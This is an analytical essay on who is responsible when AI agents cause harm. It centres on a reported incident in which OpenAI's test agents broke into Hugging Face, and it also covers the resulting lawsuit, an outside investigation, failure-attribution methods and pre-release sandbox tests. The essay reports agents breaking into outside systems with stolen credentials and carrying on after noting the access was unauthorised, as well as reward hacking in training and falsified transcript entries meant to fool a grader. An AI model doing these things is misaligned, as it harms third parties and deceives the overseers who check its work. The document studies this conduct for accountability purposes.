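OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with serious hacking. This was sensible, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. OpenAI had less reason to leave out its other protections. After the incident, it reran ExploitGym with the standard instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, and the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. If those instructions don't also lower the scores, which would need to be checked, OpenAI could have made the test much safer with almost no drawback.

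OpenAI also has AI monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and raise an alarm. They covered many of its training runs but not these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It used lessons from the incident to improve them, so the July version might have done worse. Even so, a monitor that only reads does not interfere with what a test measures, so it is hard to think of a reason other than expense for leaving it off.

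The size of the test made things worse. Some agents had budgets that let them run for days, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. Many also had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 of these among the benchmark's 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

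(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

OpenAI could have identified these tasks from the results it had. It could have removed the tasks, limited the time agents spent on them, or given agents a way to report broken tasks.

OpenAI had also unintentionally taught its agents some of this behaviour. During training, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had increased during training runs that helped produce the research model. Its staff may not have known about these cases at the time, but they knew the general problem well, since OpenAI had been studying for about a decade how models cheat to earn rewards.

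Almost everything known about these choices comes from OpenAI, because its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded its safeguards and its response from their investigation. The company had an obvious interest in presenting itself well, so its admissions deserve more weight than its reassurances.

### What others contributed

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, which would be 269 to 359 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's models failed to solve only 198, probably because OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. The creators should label or remove impossible tasks where they can. Such tasks usually only waste time, but they were dangerous here because OpenAI gave them to thousands of persistent agents that had a way out of the sandbox. The creators controlled neither the agents nor the sandbox.

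The users whose credentials were exposed online were careless. On Kiener's account they are answerable too, since they contributed to the harm and had an obligation to keep their passwords secret. They owed Hugging Face an explanation and a quick change of password. But these credentials only let the agents act as ordinary users, for example by uploading a dataset. The agents had to break in to reach the company's internal systems, which, according to KQED, are not on the public internet.

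Hugging Face's own security had flaws. Its servers ran code hidden in uploaded datasets, and a company that accepts uploads from anyone has to expect malicious ones. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company's arrangements for handling alerts may have given the agents extra time. Hugging Face has since fixed the flaws and arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. It is answerable to its customers for the weaknesses in its security, and it apologised to them for the disruption.

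None of this reduces what OpenAI owes Hugging Face. Unlike Railway, which had invited agents onto its platform, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. If a target's weak security excused an intruder, the companies with the least money for security would have the weakest claims after a break-in.

JFrog has a better excuse than OpenAI, because no one had found the flaws in its package service before the agents did. But OpenAI had decided to rely on a general-purpose download service to help contain its hacking agents.

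### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The state makes two legal claims in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight when it did not. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers the community at large. The state argues that everyone with a computer on the internet has to bear the burden of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments.

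Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also asking for money to be returned to people who lost it, and for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts once, the total for one defendant would be 80 × $2,500 = $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, the total would be $2.5 billion.

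In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other incidents, which involved the software library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, a German wiki and Australian government websites. The state says some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

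No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI's own reports confirm that it switched off safeguards, that its agents broke into Hugging Face and that staff let the June run continue. They do not confirm that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as the state alleges, or that OpenAI knowingly misled anyone. The number of incidents is hard to interpret because "losing control" could cover anything from a forbidden web search to an attack on a hospital.

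The state's account is imprecise in places. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert started the investigation and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. Either way, the agents had been on the internet for about eleven days. A separate coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI after the breach. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says the company "released" an experimental model, but the harm came from an internal test of a research model that was never released.

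### OpenAI's reply that every laboratory has this problem

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has added since July.

The first point is partly true. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from Anthropic also got out of their test environments, reached the internet and breached other organisations, so the problem was not unique to one company's software. If Anthropic took similar risks and caused similar harm, it deserves similar criticism, and OpenAI could fairly ask why California has sued only one of them.

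But this is a complaint about unequal enforcement. A driver stopped for speeding may be right that others were driving just as fast, but that does not make the speed safe. An American court rejected a similar defence in 1932, in the *T.J. Hooper* case. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about on a working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

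The reply also works against OpenAI, because if every major laboratory knows that its agents sometimes break out of tests, a laboratory running a large hacking test has to plan for it. Counting incidents alone could make the most honest company look the most dangerous. A fair comparison would need to show how many agents each company ran, how closely it watched them, how much harm they did and how soon it told the victims.

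### Why hacking law fits badly

If a person had done what these agents did, prosecutors would have an easy case. America's main hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. One of its offences covers damage caused recklessly, but only if the access was intentional. Britain's Computer Misuse Act similarly requires the hacker to know that the access is unauthorised.

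OpenAI's staff intended their agents to hack the practice programs in the test, but there is no evidence that any staff member intended them to break into Hugging Face. A company normally has criminal intent only if someone acting for it does. The nearest thing to a guilty mind in this case is in the agents' written reasoning, where some agents noted that the attack was unauthorised and continued anyway. But an agent is not a legal person, so no court can convict it, and the law has no settled way of attributing its reasoning to the company that made it.

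Dropping the requirement of intent would go too far, because the requirement protects people whose computers do harm without their knowledge. Agents took over the Modal customer's program and launched part of the attack from it. A law that ignored intent might treat that customer as a criminal, even though they were a victim of the attack.

Under civil law, Hugging Face could sue for negligence, which would require it to show carelessness but not intent. California's two claims also avoid the problem of proving intent, since they concern the danger OpenAI created and what it told the public. Moral judgment should probably take the same approach. There is much to criticize in how OpenAI ran the test, even though it did not hack Hugging Face in the way a criminal gang might have.

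### Is recklessness enough for blame?

People act recklessly when they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk, and negligently when they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. We blame people for both, usually more for recklessness, even when they didn't want the harm. If someone fires a rifle at a tree in a wood full of walkers and kills one of them, the fact that they were aiming at the tree doesn't excuse the death.

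OpenAI can reply that the test had a good purpose, since somebody has to find out what these models can do before the public gets them, and a test that removes every risk may not measure much. By Porter's standard, that purpose could justify some risk to others. But a good purpose justifies only the risks needed to achieve it, and much of this risk was unnecessary because OpenAI could have learned nearly the same things with the monitors on and the unsolvable tasks removed.

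Negligence therefore seems fairly clear, and OpenAI comes close to admitting it. OpenAI writes that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Recklessness is harder to show, because it depends on what particular people were aware of. One team knew in May that an agent had got onto the internet. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the takeover of 5 July did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. The people who approved the restart may not have included anyone who knew all of this.

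A volitionist might conclude that no one at OpenAI deserves much blame, since perhaps none of them knowingly did wrong. This would be a strange result, because OpenAI decides which teams report to which, who can stop a test and who has to be told before one restarts. If a company could avoid blame because its warnings never reached the right person, it would have a reason to keep its teams apart. The responders who let the June run continue may have been following poor rules in good faith, in which case the people who wrote the rules, or failed to write them, are more to blame than the responders. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

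OpenAI was also lucky that its agents used their administrator-level access to another company's systems mostly to look for clues about a grader. They could have deleted a great deal of other people's work. OpenAI would then have owed its victims far more, but its decision to restart the tests on 7 July would have been no more careless.

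## Finding out who caused what after the Hugging Face break-in

Before anyone can divide the blame for an incident, someone has to work out which acts and choices caused it, and whose they were. This task, called attribution, was fairly simple at PocketOS, where one agent sent one command. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents shared the work over several days. The outside researchers who studied them had far better records than most victims of an agent will get, so their report is a good test of what attribution can achieve.

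### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues spent two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free use of its models for the analysis.

Their agreement with OpenAI listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the shorter period.

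OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from cuts they mention in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigators worked from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning, commands and results. Since OpenAI had selected the transcripts, they checked how much was missing by picking 100 messages at random and searching for the agents that had written them. They estimate from this that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good check because OpenAI could not have passed it by handing over only the transcripts that suited it, unless it had also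 altered the board.

### What they learned about motive and sequence

In July, OpenAI had said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues found that getting clues about the grader was a stronger motive. They had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were seeking the grader's code or information about it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of other runs, 25 were doing a job that another agent had assigned or shared out, and 21 were trying to help the other agents. Most gave several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

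OpenAI's first explanation was therefore more incomplete than false. The correction still matters for prevention, because a company that guarded only its test answers would have left these agents with a reason to attack.

Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw an agent reason about altering its transcript, it was trying to fool the automatic grader, not a person. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all those they found were small tests. In a Guardian article quoted by Common Dreams, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote instead that the agents "took steps to hide their behavior" from OpenAI's staff.

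The order of events was clearer. The agent that started the main message board, by asking for help with an impossible task, also asked there whether anyone had a login for Hugging Face. The agent that supplied the login later found the first way into the company's files. Hundreds of agents joined in after another agent posted the method.

Something similar might have happened without the agent that started the board, because other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier. That makes it hard to call that agent the cause of the attack. Which agent went first hardly matters for deciding which people are responsible, since OpenAI had launched them all on the same test.

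Wijk and colleagues could not explain why the attack began to wind down. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think something outside the agents ended these runs, but they don't know what. If someone at OpenAI ended them for an unrelated reason, the company slowed the attack by luck.

### What they could not test

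The investigators could not use the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. So nobody could put the same agents in a slightly different situation to see whether they would behave better or worse. The agreement also excluded training and the incidents in May, so the investigators could not study how the agents had learned to behave this way.

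Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run some of the agents in the incident. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

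The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol was often biased towards the agent it was reading about. They saw no case of it lying to them, but doubt they would have caught one. Using it to summarise the evidence was like giving that job to a suspect's close relative, which a human inquiry would not normally allow. The investigators could improve the process by having another company's model label the same transcripts, then reading those on which the two models disagree.

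### Was it independent?

The investigators posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, where readers praised the work but criticised the terms of the investigation. Several thought the scope far too narrow. One objected that OpenAI could cut what it disliked and refuse to invite the same people next time, and asked for "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence. Another argued that the investigators should have withdrawn, or at least protested, when they could not see how the agents had begun to coordinate before 26 June.

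Withdrawing would have drawn attention to the limits, but the public would then have had only OpenAI's account. The worry about future invitations is harder to answer. Wijk and colleagues admit that their wish not to discourage companies from letting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and cuts, although they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB did not have this problem in Tempe, because a government agency does not need Uber's goodwill to investigate the next crash. OpenAI has a fair interest in protecting trade secrets, but a public body could read secret material and publish its conclusions.

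METR had asked for much more. In a proposal that The Decoder describes, it called on AI companies to log every serious case of agents misbehaving and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations into the worst ones. Investigators would look for root causes, such as whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the planned remedies would work.

| What METR proposed in July | What Wijk and colleagues had in August |
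|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or copies of the test environment | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Experiments that leave out part of the training data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

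METR accepted that a narrower investigation could come first and give the public some basic facts, and the August investigation did roughly that. A study of root causes would matter even more for agents that companies sell. If training had rewarded a model for getting round obstacles, the model-maker would share responsibility for what its customers' agents did, but no customer could tell from a transcript that the model had been trained this way.

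### Why one replay proves little

When a failure is rare, removing a suspected cause and running the task again once proves almost nothing. Take Owen, the bookkeeper whose agent sent a client's bank details to a stranger, an error it makes in about one run in a thousand. Suppose the maker suspects a badly worded instruction, corrects it and repeats Owen's task, and the statement reaches the right client. The agent would have got it right 99.9% of the time even with the old wording.

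The maker needs many clean runs before it can conclude that the correction helped. If the wording made no difference, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs would be 0.999ⁿ:

- 100 runs: 90%
- 1,000 runs: 37%
- 3,000 runs: 5%

So the maker needs about 3,000 harmless runs with the corrected wording before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, assuming the wording was the whole problem. If correcting it only halves the rate, to one in 2,000, the maker needs roughly 47,000 runs with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

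Even then, the maker would know only how the wording affects runs in general. If the bad wording doubled the rate of harm, about half of the harmful runs would have gone wrong anyway. More runs cannot show whether Owen's was one of them, so we cannot tell his client whether the wording caused the harm. But this does not protect the maker much, since its duty was to avoid raising the risk for all its customers.

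Restarting an agent shortly before the mistake can reduce the number of runs. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried this with agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. They asked 13 AI models to choose one step in each of 62 failed runs and propose a better action. They then restored the shop to the moment before that step, made the change and let the original agent continue five times. They measured how much more often these runs succeeded than five "placebo" runs, which restarted at the same point with the original action. Without the placebo runs, a lucky second attempt would look like a correct diagnosis. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, but there were five failures that no model could repair.

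Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed again in at least four of five unchanged restarts, because replaying a run is informative only when the outcome is stable. Owen's accident would almost certainly not have qualified. They also note that the step where someone could have rescued the task need not be the step where it began to go wrong.

Other methods are easier to satisfy. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. This can mislead when the agent's behavior varies randomly between runs. In one set of failures that Canale and Soulis cite, 6.9% of reruns succeeded without any correction. If ten replacements each had that chance of success, a step that did not cause the failure would look responsible about half the time.

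A replay may also fail to reproduce the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed-rule program instead of an AI model. The program used simulated tools that sometimes failed at random. They saved the state of the run at 24 points and restarted from each. The restarts departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the tools failed 20% of the time.

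The restarts agreed perfectly with one another, so someone who compared only the restarts would have thought the replay was faithful. Computers usually take their "random" numbers from a long fixed sequence, and the saved files did not include the program's place in it. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every restart matched the original. Users of a commercial model may not be able to save it, because the model runs on someone else's servers.

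Replay works much better for common failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which agents fixed 58.9% of a series of faults in the same software when each started from a clean copy, but only 36.5% when they inherited earlier agents' changes. OpenAI's rerun with ChatGPT's standard protections was also informative because the agents had attacked outside systems often enough for the attacks to be counted.

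The tool-maker is usually best placed to test what caused a rare harm. Owen would have to repeat his task thousands of times, which the maker's customers already do every week in their work.

### Dividing a harm among several causes

Suppose the tests are done and everyone agrees on the causes. In a simplified version of the PocketOS case, an agent deletes a company's records. The user had left a password where the agent could find it, the tool-maker let the agent delete things without asking, and the host made deletions permanent. If any of the three had acted differently, the records would have survived.

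The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases in 2004. A party that was a cause of the outcome has this degree of responsibility:

1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of her six voters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If she wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the deletion, the outcome already depends on every party, so each has a *k* of 0 and a degree of 1.

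The Shapley value gives a different answer. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members. Applied to harm, it means adding the lapses one at a time, in every possible order, and noting each time whose lapse brings the harm about. A party's value is the average over all the orders:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

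Here *n* is the number of parties, and the sum covers every group *S* that leaves out party *i*, including the empty group. |*S*| is the size of the group, and *v* is 1 if a group's lapses are enough to cause the harm and 0 otherwise. The three lapses can be added in six orders. The records disappear only when the last lapse is added, and each party's lapse comes last in two of the six orders, so each party has a value of 2/6, or a third.

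Suppose that a clinic's patient files leak. The clinic had made the folder public by mistake, and the host had a flaw that exposed every folder anyway. Either lapse was enough, so each party can say that the files would have leaked without its own lapse. Both measures still give each party a half. If the host's flaw were removed, the leak would depend on the clinic's mistake. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and the clinic's degree is a half. The same goes for the host. The Shapley value considers the two orders in which the lapses could occur. Whichever lapse comes first causes the leak, and each party comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a half.

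The last row of this table adds a case in which all three parties slipped, but the tool-maker's lapse needed only one of the others to cause harm:

| What the harm required | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The lapses of user, tool-maker and host together | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| The lapse of either the clinic or the host | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| The tool-maker's lapse, plus the user's or the host's | Tool-maker 1, the others 1/2 each | Tool-maker 2/3, the others 1/6 each |

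Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, which fits Kiener's view of shared responsibility. Shapley values always add up to the total harm, so they are more convenient for dividing damages, as a jury does when it assigns percentages of fault. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses them to estimate how much each step of a single run contributed to a failure, but it tested the method only on artificial examples with known answers.

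Neither measure reflects fault. Suppose that, in the deletion case, the host had ignored a dozen complaints, while the user had relied on a written promise that the password could do no damage. We would blame the host far more, but the numbers would stay the same, because they depend only on which combinations of lapses cause the harm. The patient who innocently took the last free slot in the clinic's diary would also have a degree of 1 for the missed treatment. Chockler and Halpern proposed a separate "degree of blame" that accounts for what a person believed beforehand. That comes closer to measuring fault, but someone still has to decide which risks the person was entitled to take.

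Shapley values also depend on how we count lapses. If the user's lawyer describes the tool-maker's single lapse as two, a missing approval step and a missing test, and both were necessary, there are now four lapses and each gets a quarter of the responsibility. The user's share falls from a third to a quarter although nobody did anything different. Carro and Lagnado found the same weakness in ordinary judgments when they split the AI into a model and a tool.

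The formulas are also hard to apply in practice, because someone has to know how often each combination of lapses leads to harm. Three lapses, each present or absent, give eight combinations, and if the harm is as rare as Owen's, each combination may need thousands of runs to measure. With ten possible contributors, as there might easily be at Hugging Face, there are 1,024 combinations. The formulas are most useful for checking whether an argument about shares is consistent. A court or company could not know enough to quote their results to two decimal places.

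### Can AI find the decisive mistake?

If people can't read millions of tokens, perhaps AI models can work out who caused what. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using failures by 127 teams of AI agents. Each agent in a team had its own job, such as browsing the web or reading files. They defined the decisive mistake as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Three human experts spent a total of 84 hours finding these steps. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers and settled disagreements by discussion.

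Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models. Showing a model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent that made the decisive mistake, and was right 53.5% of the time. Going through the log one step at a time worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, when random guessing would have scored about 12%. On the longest logs, every method scored close to zero. The models did better across many failures, usually picking out the agents that caused the most trouble. That helps a maker decide what to fix, but is much less useful to a person harmed in one particular run.

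Newer models are much better at this. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results on the same failures from a method that used Claude Opus 5. The table compares them with the best results from 2025, in both cases without telling the model the correct answer to the original task:

| | Right agent, 2025 | Right agent, 2026 | Right step, 2025 | Right step, 2026 |
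|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams assembled by a program (up to 10 steps) | 51.1% | 71.2% | 16.6% | 55.2% |
| One team designed by hand (up to 130 steps) | 53.4% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 29.3% |

A rival method found the right agent in the hand-designed team 72.4% of the time. Much of the progress seems to come from better models. When Opus 5 goes through the log one step at a time, the method used in 2025, it finds the right step in 42.4% of the shorter runs. Still, the models miss the right step in most of the longer runs, which are more like what a coding agent does overnight.

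The scores may also overstate the models' ability. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step would give the right answer between 67% and 96% of the time on existing tests. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore counts only the improvement over a guess based on position. In real incidents, always naming the last step would make whoever acted last one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

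Often there may be no single right answer about which steps caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps several experts' judgments of each failure because experts can reasonably disagree. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known error in a successful run, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a collection of 12,326 failures made this way. The cause of each failure is then certain, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Examining the internal signals of the model that reads the log has not solved the problem either. In *ReCast* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues found that these signals barely separated root causes from other steps until the team trained another system to interpret them.

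Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the more basic objection that no method that only reads transcripts can tell a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They cite a study in which agents often failed to check their work even in runs that succeeded. An investigator who saw a missing check in a failed run might name it as the cause, when these agents usually worked that way.

Even a perfect score would not settle who is morally responsible. We could know that the web-browsing agent made the decisive mistake and still not know whether its instructions were vague, its model was poorly trained or its user had given it the wrong address.

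### Which records to keep, and who should keep them

The gaps in OpenAI's records suggest which records to keep. Rebuilding the package service on 6 July was a sensible security measure, but it erased the messages the agents had left there. Most transcripts were missing small parts, often because the agents' virtual machines had reset, and none included the times of individual actions. OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, a week after agents had obtained administrator credentials for the service that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

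Two cheap precautions would have helped. A company can send its logs to a system that the agents cannot change, and it can copy the evidence before it cleans up. Beyond that, each party should keep the records it is best placed to make:

| Record | Who should keep it | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version, and the failures found in testing | Model-maker | Whether the behaviour was foreseeable |
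| Instructions, commands and results, with times | Tool-maker | What the agent did and in what order |
| Saved states of long runs, including the place in the random sequence | Tool-maker | Whether removing a suspected cause would have changed the outcome |
| The task, the access granted and any approvals | User, with a copy at the tool-maker | What the user asked for and allowed |
| Commands received, and the password used for each | Host | Whether the tool-maker's transcript is accurate |
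| Warnings received, and decisions about them | Every company involved | Who knew of the danger, and when |

Each party has a reason to describe events in its own favour, so it helps if they keep separate records. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions from its own side of the attack, so not all the evidence came from the company that had run the agents.

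The record of warnings and decisions is probably the most important for assigning blame and the easiest to neglect. Complete transcripts from July would show what every agent did and thought, but not what OpenAI's managers knew when they restarted the tests. Establishing that would require alerts, internal messages and meeting minutes.

Keeping every record would be expensive and sometimes harmful. The transcripts of a clinic's agent contain patients' names and illnesses, and storing many of them is itself a risk. A reasonable compromise is to delete routine records after a few months, keep them longer if someone reports harm, and limit who can read them. The duty to keep records should also depend on a party's means and on how many people its agents could hurt. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once can be expected to store millions of tokens for every user, unlike a volunteer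 who gives away a small program.

When a record is missing, it matters who could have kept it. A company that chose not to log its agents' actions is in a poor position to argue that nobody can prove what they did. But the clinic's manager cannot save a transcript that her tool never shows her, so she should not lose a dispute with the tool's maker for lacking one.

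## What testing before release can show: the case of Claude Mythos 5.2

Model-makers test their models before release, and when an agent later does harm, they can point to those tests as proof that they took care. The strength of this defence depends on what the tests could have found.

Anthropic's review of its newest model is a useful case because the company published so much of it. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released the model in two forms, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Claude Fable 5.2 is open to anyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. Anthropic also published a system card, a report on its tests of the model and their results.

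### The sandbox test and the decision to release

PocketOS lost its database because an agent found and used a token that nobody had given it for the job. Anthropic tests for this kind of behaviour by putting a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counting how often it uses credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

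The tests used a weak sandbox, which makes misbehaviour easier and lets testers see enough of it to count, so customers should not expect their own agents to misbehave 3.1% of the time. The figures are more useful for comparing models, but only when the gap is large. If each model faced 1,000 scenarios, chance could move the 3.1% by about a percentage point in either direction, so the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would not show which model behaves better. Anthropic would need roughly 120,000 scenarios per model to detect a difference that small reliably. The improvement on Mythos 5 is far too big to be chance, even if there were only a hundred scenarios.

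Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2's risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as "low" and released the model. The rating's recent history is a reason for caution. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 rated the risk "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its general estimate to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating covers serious harm in general, so a model could do badly in the sandbox test and still deserve a good rating. But Mythos 5, which Anthropic had rated "very low" risk, went outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios.

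The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the new rating but criticises how Anthropic reaches such decisions. "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and he asks what higher score on the biology tests would have changed the outcome. This matters for responsibility because a company that would have released the model whatever the result can't use the test to show that it was careful. A company would have a much stronger defence if it had written down beforehand which result would stop the release.

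Vetting customers keeps Mythos away from people who might misuse it, but it does little to stop an agent from finding a password and using it without permission, because that happens without anyone intending harm. Everyone who uses Fable also gets the same underlying model.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tool-maker runs an agent *n* times and nothing goes wrong. If the chance of failure on each run is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the test leaves open, statisticians usually look for the *p* that would give such a clean result only 5% of the time:

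(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
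| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. An agent that passes 3,000 runs may fail once in a thousand uses, once in a million or never, and the test cannot show which.

### Why the true rate may be higher

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but a tool-maker usually repeats a limited set of tasks. If it runs 30 tasks a hundred times each, it has 3,000 runs, but it has learned about only 30 situations. Survey statisticians correct for this by working out an effective number of runs:

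*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of repeats per task, and ρ (rho) measures how similar two runs of the same task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 repeats and a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 59 independent runs. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 5%, or 50,000 failures in a million uses. The tool-maker would learn much more from running 3,000 different tasks once each.

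Agents can also fail together after release. At OpenAI, agents that read a shared message board joined an attack in large numbers, so a low average failure rate would have been a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work. If one real task in a hundred were of a kind the tests left out, and the agent failed one time in ten on those tasks, they alone would produce 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 failures per use, or a thousand in a million uses. Three million test runs without a failure would not reveal this problem, because none of them would have included such tasks.

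Finally, the product on sale has to be the one that the company tested, and it may not be. METR (2026) reviewed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, but its observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concern a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Even after release, a customer may not always get the new model. Pogorelec explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic has an older model answer it. The tool-maker's own software can also affect how a model behaves. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems far less often with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, so a failure rate measured with one set of instructions and software may be badly wrong for another.

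### Forecasting failures that the test did not produce

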